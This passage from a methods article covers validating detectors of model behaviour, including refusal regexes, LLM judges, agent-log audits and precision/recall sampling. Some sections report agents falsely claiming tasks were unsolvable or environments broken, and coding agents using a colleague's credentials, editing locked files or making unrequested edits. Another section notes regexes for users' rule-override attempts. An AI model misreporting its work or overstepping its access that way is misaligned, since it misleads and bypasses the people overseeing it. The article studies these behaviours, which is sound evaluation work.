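| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
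| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |

Llama-3 70B mostly ignored the requested format on the MATH benchmark, and the regex could not parse 92% of its responses, compared with 18.5% for Llama-3 8B. A parsing failure lowers the score only if the answer was correct, so the loss in score is smaller than the share of unparsed responses.

Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly but tended to give more than the short answer in the key. Suppose the key is "motor neurons" and the extracted answer is "the signal travels through the motor neurons". The answer contains all the words in the key, but they make up only two of its seven words. The usual form of the overlap measure combines these shares, 1 and 2/7, into a score of 2 × (1 × 2/7) / (1 + 2/7) ≈ 0.44. This is below a cutoff of 0.5, so the answer counts as wrong.

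A better extraction pattern, or a second detector used only where the regex finds no answer, could help Llama in mathematics but would do almost nothing for Gemma on passages. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers and tested it both as a fallback after parsing failures and on every response. On passage questions, the regex alone agreed with the reference labels 73.0% of the time. Adding the small model as a fallback raised agreement to 75.2%, and using it on every response raised it to 89.2%. The pipeline in Young's study has the same limitation as the fallback, since its language models never review what the regex has already accepted.

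The reference labels came from a language model, so the researchers had 11 people label a random sample of the responses. The people agreed with the model on 97.5% of 3,212 labels. Some of the 80 disagreements were human mistakes, and many others involved answers that could reasonably be judged either way. The regex's rate of disagreement with the reference labels ranged from 11% on multiple choice to 27% on passages, far more than an error rate of about 2.5% in those labels could explain.

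The small model's advantage over the regex may be somewhat overstated, because it learned from about a million labels from the same Nemotron model that produced the answer key. It could have learned some of that model's mistakes, which the test would score as correct. It still needs little computation, taking about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor.

### A task that suited rules

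Simple rules can also beat trained models at matching responses to answer options. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared a rule-based detector with small language models fine-tuned for the task. Each had to assign a response to one of the options or label it as having no clear choice.

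The rules split every option into words and numbers and look for each part in the response. The option "3. sometimes" has two parts, so it scores 1 if the response contains both "3" and "sometimes" and 0.5 if it contains only one. The label is the option with the highest score, or "none" if nothing matches or two options tie.

Against human labels, the rules had the highest accuracy on all three sets of questions in the main comparison:

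| Questions | Responses | Rules | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological questionnaire | 1,068 | 96% | 90% |
| School science (ARC) | 481 | 90% | 88% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 498 | 74% | 65% |

Further tuning narrowed the gap. One fine-tuned model matched the rules on the psychological questionnaire, and another reached 73% on MMLU-Pro, but none did better than the rules. The rules also needed no training and took under a second per set, while the fine-tuned models in the main comparison took 20 seconds to about two minutes on a graphics processor.

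The task suited rules because the evaluator knew every possible answer in advance and models often repeated an option's number or wording. Regexes for refusals have no fixed list of answers to match. The rules did worst on MMLU-Pro, where responses were longer and often discussed the question before answering. One question in that benchmark, on the pH of lemon juice, has both 2 and 7 as options. If a response were "About 2, well below the neutral value of 7", the rules would give both options the full score, and the tie would produce "none" although the answer is clear.

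The codebook also helped the rules, because it required annotators to label a paraphrase "none" if the response contained no number or other label identifying the option. One model, asked how often it was unable to get what it wanted from life, replied that it was "rarely, if ever" unable to achieve its goals. Most people would take that as "never or seldom", but the correct label under the codebook was "none", which a search for matching words also tends to produce. Stroligo and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models might do better under a more lenient codebook.

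Like Li and Liu in their test on financial summaries, they discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed, including 126 of about 600 for MMLU-Pro. All the accuracy figures are therefore probably too high, though it isn't clear which detector's figures are inflated more.

The fine-tuned models also had weaker training data. They were trained on about 35,000 examples, most of them made by inserting answer options into template sentences and paraphrasing the results. The small model in *BERT-as-a-Judge* was trained on about a million real responses and clearly beat the regex on multiple-choice questions, although it judged whether answers were correct rather than identifying the chosen option. The workshop comparison also left out LLM judges, so its result is evidence against only one kind of trained classifier on one kind of task.

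## Audits of detectors on real conversations and agent logs

Most of the tests so far used answers to questions written by researchers, so they knew roughly what kind of text to expect. Real users paste in stories and source code, and many send the same popular prompt. Agents get stuck in loops, and the software around them fails. A few audits have measured how detectors perform on such material, usually by having someone read a small number of flagged outputs.

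### Word lists for hostile users

A 2026 study of how people mistreat chatbots searched 777,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a website where people try out and compare models. The researchers wrote 92 regexes in eight lists to find hostility aimed at the model: profanity, insults, threats, attempts to override the model's rules, sexual coercion, aggressive demands, identity-based hate and false claims of authority. They wrote three more lists to find apologies, refusals and hedges in the model's replies.

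Under the study's codebook, a match in a user's message counted only if the user was speaking in their own voice and addressing the assistant. Pasted text, fiction, code and hostility towards someone else didn't count. An LLM judge labelled samples of the flagged text, and one of the authors then relabelled some of it without seeing the judge's labels.

| List | Whose text | Precision, LLM judge | Precision, human |
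|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to override the model's rules | user | 82.4% | not checked |
| Profanity | user | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Apologies | model | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Refusals | model | 76.7% | not checked |
| Hedges | model | 18.3% | not checked |

The author read 55 messages flagged for profanity and confirmed 9 of them as hostility towards the model, a precision of 16.4% (95% interval 8.9% to 28.3%). Under the codebook, the label depends on whom the user is swearing at, but the detector matches swear words whatever their target, including those in a pasted story. The researchers had expected this problem and set the detector to ignore matches in the middle of long messages. That removed 23% of the profanity flags, but most of the remaining ones were still wrong.

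The apology list has only four patterns, for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "my apologies". The author confirmed 16 of its 18 flags, or 88.9% (67.2% to 96.9%). A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" is usually apologising. Searching the model's text doesn't guarantee precision, though. Most matches for the hedge list, which includes phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "maybe", came from fiction and role play that the model had written.

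The author relabelled the first items in each sample instead of a random selection. One sample was sorted by category, so profanity was the only one of the eight user lists that a human checked, and the 82.4% for override attempts comes entirely from the LLM judge's labels. Repeats made up 66% of the flags for override attempts, so one copied prompt can supply many correct flags or many wrong ones, and a confidence interval that treats each message as independent will be too narrow.

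### How the study's findings changed

The dataset came with labels from OpenAI's moderation system, which the researchers used as a second detector. It agreed poorly with the word lists (κ = 0.12), mainly because it flags toxic content whoever the target is. For example, it flags a request for a racist story, although the user isn't attacking the assistant. Among messages that only the moderation system flagged, the LLM judge found hostility towards the assistant in about 8%.

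Together, the two detectors flagged about 5% of users' messages. The researchers then excluded the moderation flags for sexual and violent content and adjusted the rest for measured precision, which lowered the estimate to 0.90%. The drop comes from both a narrower definition and the removal of false positives. The 5% figure would have badly overstated the rate at which people abuse chatbots.

The study's other main finding, that users were hostile more often after the model apologised, became stronger when the researchers counted only the word lists with a precision of at least 30%. The full set of lists flagged a hostile user message after 3.16% of the model's apologies and 1.66% of its other replies. With only the more precise lists, the figures were 1.40% and 0.56%, so the ratio rose from 1.9 to 2.5. With controls for reply length and similar factors, the odds ratio rose from 1.56 to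 1.69. These increases would be expected if many of the false positives were unrelated to apologies, because such errors add to both groups and pull the ratio towards 1. Controlling for whether the user had already been hostile changed the odds ratio more, lowering it from 1.56 to 1.25.

Missed hostility is a more serious problem for the 0.90% figure. The researchers drew 300 messages that neither detector had flagged, and one author labelled 29 of them. Four of the 29 contained mistreatment (13.8%, 95% confidence interval 5.5% to 30.6%). Three were templates that pressed the model to produce content or play a role, and one pushed it into explicit role play.

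About 95% of all messages were unflagged. If the rate of mistreatment among those were 5.5%, the lower end of the interval, the missed cases would make up about 5% of all messages, nearly six times the study's estimate of 0.90%. The 29 messages all came from one part of the dataset and weren't a random sample of it, so the true figure could lie outside the interval. But the result is a good reason to treat 0.90% as a minimum, and labelling the other 271 messages would have improved the estimate with little extra work.

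### Twenty flags per detector

A second audit of real conversations is even smaller, but it covers more detectors. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot responses and the user's reply to each, from two public collections, ShareChat and WildChat. They used phrase lists to detect features of the responses, such as refusals, expressions of doubt and appeals to outside authority ("research suggests"). While writing the lists, they read matches from both collections and removed phrases that caused predictable errors. For example, they stopped counting "think" on its own as a sign of uncertainty because people often use it to introduce an opinion they don't doubt.

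They then froze the lists, and one person read about 20 flagged responses for each of ten detectors. Precision ranged from 67% for appeals to authority to 85% for expressions of confidence. It was 75% for the refusal list, close to the 77% in the mistreatment study. It was 72% for the uncertainty list, compared with 18% for the hedge list, which does include "I think". The conversations and codebooks also differ, so the words in the lists may explain only part of that gap.

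Twenty flags are enough to rule out near-perfect precision, but too few to rank one detector against another. If 15 of 20 flags are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, which includes the result of every detector in the audit. Biswas and Lin also used only one coder, so part of the difference between two detectors could come from how that person interpreted the two definitions. They didn't sample unflagged responses, so the recall of all ten detectors is unknown.

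A rough precision estimate can be enough to support some claims. Appeals to authority appeared in 31.9% of the responses that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply, and web addresses in 1.33%, a ratio of 24 to 1. Applying the 67% precision lowers the ratio to 16 to 1. When Biswas and Lin tried precisions from 43% to 85%, the ratio stayed between about 10 to 1 and 20 to 1, so false positives can't explain the gap. Missing data might explain some of it, because the saved conversations can omit sources that the user saw on screen. Improving the phrase lists would not recover those sources.

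### Refusals spread over a whole transcript

The behaviour may not show in any single message of an agent's log. An agent can refuse at first and comply later, so the LLM judge that replaced the Cybench keyword search read whole transcripts.

The judge assigned one of four labels, depending on whether the agent made an earnest attempt, refused at some point but still made real progress, avoided the task without openly refusing, or refused persistently and never attempted it. In early trials the judge sometimes started continuing the agent's task instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its instructions.

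One researcher then labelled 400 transcripts, a quarter of the dataset. On whether the agent refused, the judge had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998, so both precision and recall were above 99%. Its choice among the four labels matched the researcher's 99.0% of the time.

While reviewing those results, the researchers also noticed that some agents dropped the task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the computer environment was broken. They added such cases to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the judge on the validation set. Because they had used that set to revise the definition, the second run wasn't an independent test. Relying on a single labeller is also a bigger limitation here than the near-perfect score suggests, because an agent that wrongly reports a broken environment might be avoiding the task or might be mistaken, and a second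 labeller could judge the same case differently.

The team still uses a regex to find "command not found" errors in the agents' tool output. Software prints that message in fixed wording, so a regex suits it well.

### A corrected number that looks like a missing check

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, audited detectors that search an agent's log for patterns of actions. They gave agents school arithmetic problems and a calculator deliberately set to return a wrong number in about 15% of calls. The agents were not warned about the errors, and their responses were not scripted.

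One detector, for verification, looks for a repeated calculator call or a claim to have checked. Another, for propagation, looks for the wrong number in the model's later working. The two can give a puzzling pair of labels:

1. The model asks the calculator for a quantity whose correct value is 30.
2. The calculator returns 29.
3. The model continues its working with 30, without calling the calculator again or mentioning an error.
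4. The propagation detector finds no later use of 29 and records that the error didn't spread.
5. The verification detector finds no second call and records no check.

Both labels are correct under the detectors' rules. But a reader who sees only "no check" would probably conclude that the model trusted the calculator, when in fact it had ignored the calculator's result.

In their main experiment, Adeniji and colleagues gave eight models 500 problems each, twice. The table shows four of the models. The two middle columns cover only faults where the log shows which value the model used.

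| Model | Used the wrong number | Replaced it silently | Runs labelled as containing a repeated call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 10% | 85% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 42% | 16% |
| nemotron-3-ultra | 2% | 10% | 28% |

Llama and Mistral are almost identical in the last column, since neither ever seems to check. Ranking models by verification rate would miss the most important difference between these two, which is that Llama used most of the wrong numbers it received, while Mistral replaced most of those it received.

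The shares of errors counted as silent are probably somewhat too high for some models. An error counts as silent if a keyword search finds no mention of it, and the search covers only the text the company returns, which often leaves out the model's reasoning.

Silent replacement also requires a model to know roughly what the answer should be. A second task used the same calculator on chemistry data, with numbers such as −46.2465 that a model can't easily work out unaided. Five models used the calculator's wrong results in 63% of the decidable cases, compared with 11% for the same models in arithmetic, and none of them repeated a faulty calculation. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the size of the errors differed between the tasks. Still, a verification rate measured on easy arithmetic is a poor guide to what a model does on harder material.

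### What readers of the logs found

One of the authors compared the detectors' labels with their own reading of 90 logs from a pilot experiment. For the verification detector, 81 logs were comparable, and the labels agreed on 67 of them, or 83%. Nearly all of these logs contained no verification, so agreement was easy to reach by chance, and kappa was only 0.29. The published counts imply this table:

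| | Author: verified | Author: not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: verified | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: not verified | 2 | 63 |

The detector's precision on these logs was therefore 25%. All 12 false positives occurred because the detector treats any repeated calculator call as a check, and an agent stuck in a loop repeats its calls constantly. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from nemotron-3-ultra, the model that loops most, so its 28% in the earlier table may partly measure loops. In the two cases the detector missed, the model explained that the calculator was wrong but didn't calculate again.

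This review had serious weaknesses, which Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge. The author chose logs partly by the detectors' flags and could see the automatic labels. For 67 of the 90 logs, the author confirmed all the labels in one step. The detector for correct final answers agreed with the author in all 67 cases compared, but every one of those came from the one-step confirmations.

Two other people then labelled 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing any earlier labels. Both agreed poorly with the verification detector (κ = 0.28 and −0.18), but they agreed hardly any better with each other (κ = 0.29). People don't agree on what counts as verification in these logs, so the 25% precision from the author's review is one person's estimate and doesn't by itself show that the detector is faulty.

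The same two people also read 60 individual calculator faults, and how often they agreed depended on the question. They agreed on which number the model went on to use in 32 of 35 cases, but on whether it had silently replaced the wrong number in only 24 of 42. Measured against each person's labels, the silent-replacement detector had a precision of 87% and 75%, and an estimated recall of 50% and 71%. These errors make every percentage in the "replaced it silently" column approximate, but they are too small to explain its range from 10% to 85%.

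### Labels that carry their evidence

Adeniji and colleagues propose that evaluators store more than a yes or no for each label. For the log with 29 and 30, a record on their plan could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Automatic label | no check found |
| Evidence | calculator returned 29; the next step uses 30; no second call |
| Did the question apply? | yes, the calculator's result was wrong |
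| Did the run finish? | yes |
| Known risk | the detector can't see a correction made without a second call |
| Human correction | recovered silently (stored beside the automatic label, not in place of it) |

The third field matters because a detector can return an answer even when the log doesn't contain one. If neither 29 nor 30 appears again, the log doesn't show whether the error spread. Counting such cases as "did not spread" would credit the model with robustness that hasn't been shown. In the pilot, the propagation detector couldn't decide 56 of nemotron-3-ultra's 155 faults. After Adeniji and colleagues improved the detector, that number fell to 6 on the same faults. In most of the original undecided cases, the detector had failed to recognise a number in the text, sometimes only because of a space before a minus sign.

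The fourth field separates technical failures from behaviour. gpt-oss-20b appeared to answer only 52% of the chemistry questions correctly when its tools worked. In many runs, however, the server had returned the model's tool requests as plain text, so the tools never ran. On the runs that the server handled correctly, the model scored 97%.

An evaluator who uses regexes can keep most of this record with very little effort by saving the matched words, their position, the speaker and whether the response was complete. A reader could then dismiss a match on a swear word in a pasted story within seconds. The record helps much less with false negatives, because an unflagged message has no matched words to save. The four cases of mistreatment among the 29 unflagged messages were found only because someone read messages that no detector had flagged.

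## Estimating precision and recall from samples

Evaluators often check a pattern detector by opening a few flagged outputs and reporting that they look right. This spot check is useful while the evaluator is still writing the pattern, because it quickly reveals a very bad one, but it is poor evidence of precision. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, 160 of the detector's 258 flags were correct, a precision of 62%, yet three flags picked at random would all be correct about 24% of the time. Most spot checks also aren't random, because evaluators tend to open the first flagged outputs in the file, which may all be responses to the same prompt.

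### A random sample of flags

To estimate precision, the evaluator randomly shuffles all the flagged outputs and has a person label the first 50, say. The evaluator should fix that number in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good tends to overestimate precision.

Suppose 31 of the 50 flags are correct. The estimate is 62%, but another 50 flags would have given a slightly different figure, so the evaluator should also report a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, produces a range containing the true value about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a share:

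(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of sampled flags that are correct, n is the number of sampled flags, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.62 and n = 50, the interval runs from 48% to 74%.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which works fairly well when p̂ is near 50%. But if all 50 sampled flags are correct, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though a sample of 50 can't rule out false positives among the detector's other flags.

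The rule of three estimates how large a share of a detector's flags could be wrong when a sample of them contains no errors. If a share e of all flags are wrong, the chance of drawing n flags without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, for series of more than 30 patients. For 50 correct flags, the limit is 3/50, so up to 6% of the detector's flags could still be wrong. The Wilson interval gives a limit of 7% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end.

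| Flags read | 95% interval if about 62% are correct | Width | Possible error rate if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 78% | 39 points | 14% |
| 50 | 48% to 74% | 26 points | 6% |
| 100 | 52% to 71% | 19 points | 3% |
| 200 | 55% to 68% | 13 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 59% to 65% | 6 points | 0.3% |

(In the first row, 12 of the 20 flags are correct, and the 14% comes from the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for so few.)

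Halving the width of the confidence interval for a detector's precision takes about four times as many flags. Fifty flags are enough to distinguish a detector that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. An evaluator would need to read about 900 flags from each detector to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% precision.

The width of the confidence interval depends on how many flags the person reads. The total number the detector produced hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of it. With only 258 flags, as in the example, the evaluator should read them all, which leaves no sampling error in the precision figure.

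### Why flags can't reveal recall

Recall cannot be estimated from flagged responses alone, because it also depends on how many cases the detector missed. Suppose a detector flags the same 258 responses in two collections, 160 of them correctly. If it missed 40 cases in the first collection and 1,440 in the second, its recall is 80% in the first and 10% in the second. A reviewer who judged every flagged response perfectly would still get identical results for both collections.

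Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, showed that even people who know their material well can badly overestimate recall. Lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit needed to search almost 40,000 documents with STAIRS, an IBM program that finds documents by the words they contain. Two paralegals turned each lawyer's requests into searches and revised them until that lawyer was satisfied that they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. On average across the 40 requests measured, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches had found only 20% of the relevant documents.

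The paralegals had failed to predict the wording of relevant documents. One request concerned an accident, so they searched for "accident" together with several names. Many relevant documents instead called it an "incident", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People who might have been to blame tended to choose the milder words. The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

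Single words often returned thousands of documents, so the paralegals had to require several words at once, and each added requirement excludes some relevant documents. If 70% of relevant documents contain one word, 60% contain another and the two occur independently, only 42% contain both. A keyword list that accepts any one of its phrases avoids this loss, so the 20% recall doesn't predict the recall of regex detectors. The lawyers' confidence is more relevant to evaluators. They had read hundreds of good results and could not have learned from them that four fifths of the relevant documents were missing.

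### Reading unflagged outputs

To estimate recall, someone has to label outputs that the detector left alone. The example has 9,742 of these. Suppose a person reads a random 300 and finds one that shows the behaviour. Each output in the sample represents about 32 unflagged outputs, so the estimate is about 32 misses. If the evaluator has also read all 258 flags and confirmed 160, the estimated recall is:

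160 / (160 + 32) ≈ 83%

The estimate is close to the true figure of 80%, but only by luck. The collection contains 40 misses, and a random sample of 300 unflagged outputs would include 1.2 of them on average. The table shows what the evaluator would conclude from slightly different draws.

| Misses found in 300 | Estimated misses in 9,742 | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
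| 0 | 0 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 1 | 32 | 83% | 47% to 99% |
| 2 | 65 | 71% | 41% to 95% |
| 3 | 97 | 62% | 36% to 89% |

In the second row, the interval for the number of misses runs from about 1 to 180, and 180 misses would put recall at 47%. The first row is the most dangerous because about 29% of such samples would contain no misses. An evaluator who then reported 100% recall without an interval would make the same mistake as the surgeons with complication rates of zero.

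*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines how to calculate intervals for recall in legal searches, where a party to a lawsuit may have to hand over hundreds of thousands of documents from a collection of millions. An exact 95% interval contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples but is often wider than necessary, while an approximate one aims for 95% on average and can fall short in particular cases. The table's recall intervals are based on exact intervals for the number of misses. For one miss in a sample of 300, the Wilson interval, which is approximate, would give about 6 to 182 misses instead of 1 to 180, so the choice of method matters much less here than the tiny number of misses in the sample.

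The table also treats the 160 correct flags as known. If the evaluator had read only 50 flags and found 31 correct, the total number of correct flags could be from about 124 to 191, and an interval for recall would have to allow for that uncertainty too.

Reading more unflagged outputs narrows the interval for recall, but slowly. The evaluator would need to read about 2,400 of them to find ten misses, which would narrow the interval to roughly 69% to 89%. That much reading reduces the labour saved, which was the main reason to use the detector.

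### Verification bias

Pooling the two sets of labels without accounting for how the evaluator selected them produces a different error. Suppose the evaluator calculates the measures from a single file of all 258 flagged outputs and the 300 unflagged ones. The file contains 160 true positives and one false negative, so recall appears to be over 99%. Specificity appears to be 75%, although it is actually 99%. The file contains every flagged output but only about 3% of the unflagged ones, so it leaves out nearly all the false negatives and true negatives.

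Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises because doctors rarely order an invasive test for a patient whose first result was normal. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found the bias in 54% of them.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each group of verified cases up to the size of the group it came from:

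recall = (F × p) / (F × p + U × m)

F and U are the total numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and p and m are the shares of the flagged and unflagged samples that show the behaviour. This formula gave the 83% estimate above.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example. A scan gives abnormal results for 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan detects only 57%.

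The correction removes the bias, but the corrected recall is still imprecise when the sample contains few misses. If the 40 biopsies on patients with normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected recall would have been 77%, compared with 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected recall of 100%. They calculate that a single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. In a heart-disease study with 32 false negatives, recall was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40. Evaluators should therefore report the number of misses they found as well as the number of outputs they read.

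This problem does not affect the precision estimate if the evaluator chose which outputs to read based only on whether the detector had flagged them. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the estimate is then unbiased because it requires only a fair sample of flagged outputs. It becomes biased if other information affects the choice, for example if a reader picks the flagged outputs that look most interesting.

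The same condition applies to the unflagged sample. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) used data from a study that gave 403 men three screening tests for prostate cancer and offered a biopsy to anyone with a positive result. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because a computer program detected something on his scan. Applying the Begg and Greenes correction literally would mean assuming that the other 220 men all had cancer or all didn't, depending on his result. Day and colleagues repeat the advice that studies should verify a random share of the people who test negative.

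### Looking where misses are likely

When misses are rare, an evaluator who reads a simple random sample of the unflagged outputs spends most of the time on outputs that the detector was right not to flag. The evaluator can do better by dividing the unflagged outputs into groups, called strata, and reading a larger share of the groups that probably contain misses. For a refusal detector, one such group could hold outputs that match a looser version of the regex or that a second detector flags.

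Suppose this group contains 150 of the 9,742 unflagged outputs. The evaluator has the resources to check 750 of them, so a person reads the whole group and a random 600 of the rest.

| Stratum | Unflagged outputs | Read | Misses found | Each output read represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-matches and the second detector's flags | 150 | 150 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| All other unflagged outputs | 9,592 | 600 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

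The estimated number of misses is 32, which gives a recall of 83%. The first stratum contributes no sampling error because the person read all of it. In the second, the person found no misses in 600 outputs, but the same exact method as before gives an upper limit of 59 misses for the stratum. The total is therefore between 32 and 91, which puts recall between 64% and 83%. A simple random sample of 750 outputs would typically have contained three misses and given a recall interval of about 59% to 95%, nearly twice as wide.

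The weights in the fifth column are essential. If the evaluator ignored them and treated the 750 outputs as one random sample, the 32 misses would scale up to an estimated 416 in the whole collection, and the estimated recall would drop to 28%.

Neglecting the large stratum is also a mistake. If the person had read only 150 of the other outputs and found no misses, up to 233 could remain in that stratum, and recall could be as low as 38%, which is worse than the 47% from the original random sample of 300. Near-matches are a good place to find misses that resemble the detector's patterns, but a refusal in completely new wording will usually be in the large stratum.

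For most requests in Blair and Maron's study, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be impractically large. Blair and Maron instead drew random samples from subsets of the unretrieved documents that seemed likely to contain relevant ones, and sent the samples to the lawyers without revealing that they weren't ordinary search results. They couldn't count relevant documents outside those subsets, so the 20% is an estimated upper bound on recall. They thought they might have found less than half of the relevant documents that the searches had missed.

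The project took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Estimating recall for a refusal detector costs far less, because the texts are shorter and the readers don't have to be lawyers, but most of the work is still reading texts that turn out to contain no refusal.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) shows both the usefulness and the limits of weighting. Lim and Neo took real sessions between people and a coding agent, cut them off partway, and had a language model play the user from that point on to see whether the agent would overstep what the user had asked for. Three LLM judges each looked for one behaviour: using a colleague's login credentials, changing a file that was locked against editing, or editing files when the user had only asked questions.

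Lim and Neo checked the judges on just 30 audits, ten for each judge. Of each ten, the judge had flagged four and not flagged three, and the other three were borderline. The annotator didn't know the judge's verdicts. Flagged audits were far more common in this sample than overall, so Lim and Neo weighted each stratum by its size in the full set, a method that would also apply to a regex.

For the credentials judge, precision and recall were both 100%. But the judge flagged only 1 to 6 of every 100 audits, depending on the model. If few of the unflagged audits counted as borderline, each of the three clear negatives in the sample represented more than 90 others. If the annotator had found the behaviour in just one of the three, the estimated recall would have fallen from 100% to roughly 10%. Lim and Neo rightly describe the exercise as a check for serious faults in the judges, not a tight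 estimate of their error rates, and the 100% should be quoted only with that warning.

The check exposed one disagreement. The judge for unrequested edits had a weighted precision of 55% because the annotator rejected three flags where the agent had changed only comments or documentation. The written rule counted any edit, so Lim and Neo considered those three flags correct.

### Many responses to one prompt

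All the intervals so far assume that outputs are independent. Evaluators often collect many responses to each prompt, and those responses tend to resemble one another. If a proofreading prompt leads a model to write "I'm unable to find a mistake", a refusal regex may wrongly flag every response to that prompt, and an evaluator who reads ten of them learns little more than from reading one.

The effective sample size is a rough way to allow for this:

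n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of outputs read, m is the number from each prompt, and ρ measures how similar the labels within a prompt are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the 50 sampled flags came from ten prompts, with five from each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is 50/3, or about 17. If 31 flags are correct, the precision estimate is still 62%, but the Wilson interval widens from 48–74% to about 39–81%.

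Lim and Neo ran into an extreme case when they tested how realistic their audits were. An LLM judge compared each audit with real sessions, and the audit's score was how often the judge picked it as more realistic. The 90 audits came from only ten original sessions, each continued with three models in three scenarios. About 92% of the variation in scores was between sessions. With ρ at about 0.92 and nine audits per session, the effective sample size was only about 11. Lim and Neo therefore averaged the scores within each session and calculated their interval from those ten averages.

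Evaluators can do the same with prompts when each one has contributed a similar number of outputs. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculates precision or recall for each draw, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Neither method is reliable with very few prompts. Reading one response from each of 50 prompts is usually better than reading five from each of ten.

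Clustering can hide misses too. The 40 misses in the example might all be responses to two unusual prompts. An evaluator who read every unflagged response to a random tenth of the prompts would probably see neither of those two prompts and conclude from about 970 outputs that the detector missed nothing.

Some collections draw heavily on one source. About 31% of the sessions available to Lim and Neo came from a single software project, so they took sessions from each project in turn, up to a limit of four per project. This gave them 100 sessions from 41 projects and a much wider range of situations, but small projects count for more in their results than in the original collection. An evaluator who wants the rate for the original collection has to reweight the sessions to match each project's original share, as with strata.

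If 200 users pasted in the same prompt and the detector flagged all 200 messages, a person needs to label the text only once, provided the context doesn't affect the label. All 200 messages count towards the precision estimate if the evaluator is measuring how often flags in the real traffic are correct, but they count as one cluster in the confidence interval.

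## What a human-labelled validation set must contain

A sampling plan determines which outputs people label, but the resulting precision and recall are only as reliable as their labels. A confidence interval doesn't show whether two annotators followed different definitions, or whether an annotator saw the detector's result before labelling.

Suppose an evaluator wants to validate a detector of false identity claims. The detector is a version of the stricter pattern from the Alder example, with names and introductions in English and Chinese. The evaluator plans to report how often Alder and a second hypothetical model, Birch, claim to be another company's model.

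### The codebook, the unit and the context

The evaluator writes the codebook before anyone labels the validation set. Without one, annotators settle hard cases as they meet them, and the hundredth label may follow a different rule from the tenth. An evaluator who writes the codebook after seeing the detector's results may be tempted to define the behaviour as whatever the detector finds.

Definitions that look complete often fail on real text, so the evaluator should first try the codebook on a few dozen outputs that won't be in the validation set. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) compared the sources cited by Wikipedia and by Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. Their coding manual sorts sources into eight types. During pilot coding, they found that a CNN report on YouTube could count as journalism or as user-generated content,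 so they added a rule to classify each source by the specific work, whatever website hosts it. Of 584 citations to the opinion sections of six news sites, 517 were labelled as opinion, whereas a coder who went by the website would have labelled them all as news.

For Alder and Birch, the unit is one answer. Annotators see the whole conversation up to that answer, any system prompt, and a sheet of facts about who made each model. The codebook entry keeps the earlier definition of a false identity claim and adds rules for borderline cases:

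| Case | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asked "Are you Claude?", the model answers "Yes, I am." | claim | Read the answer together with the question. |
| "I'm Claude. Sorry, I'm Alder." | claim | A later correction doesn't cancel an assertion. |
| "I might be a version of Claude." | no claim | A guess is not an assertion. |
| "I'm built on Qwen", and the fact sheet confirms it | no claim | True statements about a base model don't count. |
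| "I am DeepSeek", in a role play the user asked for | no claim | Requested fiction doesn't count. |
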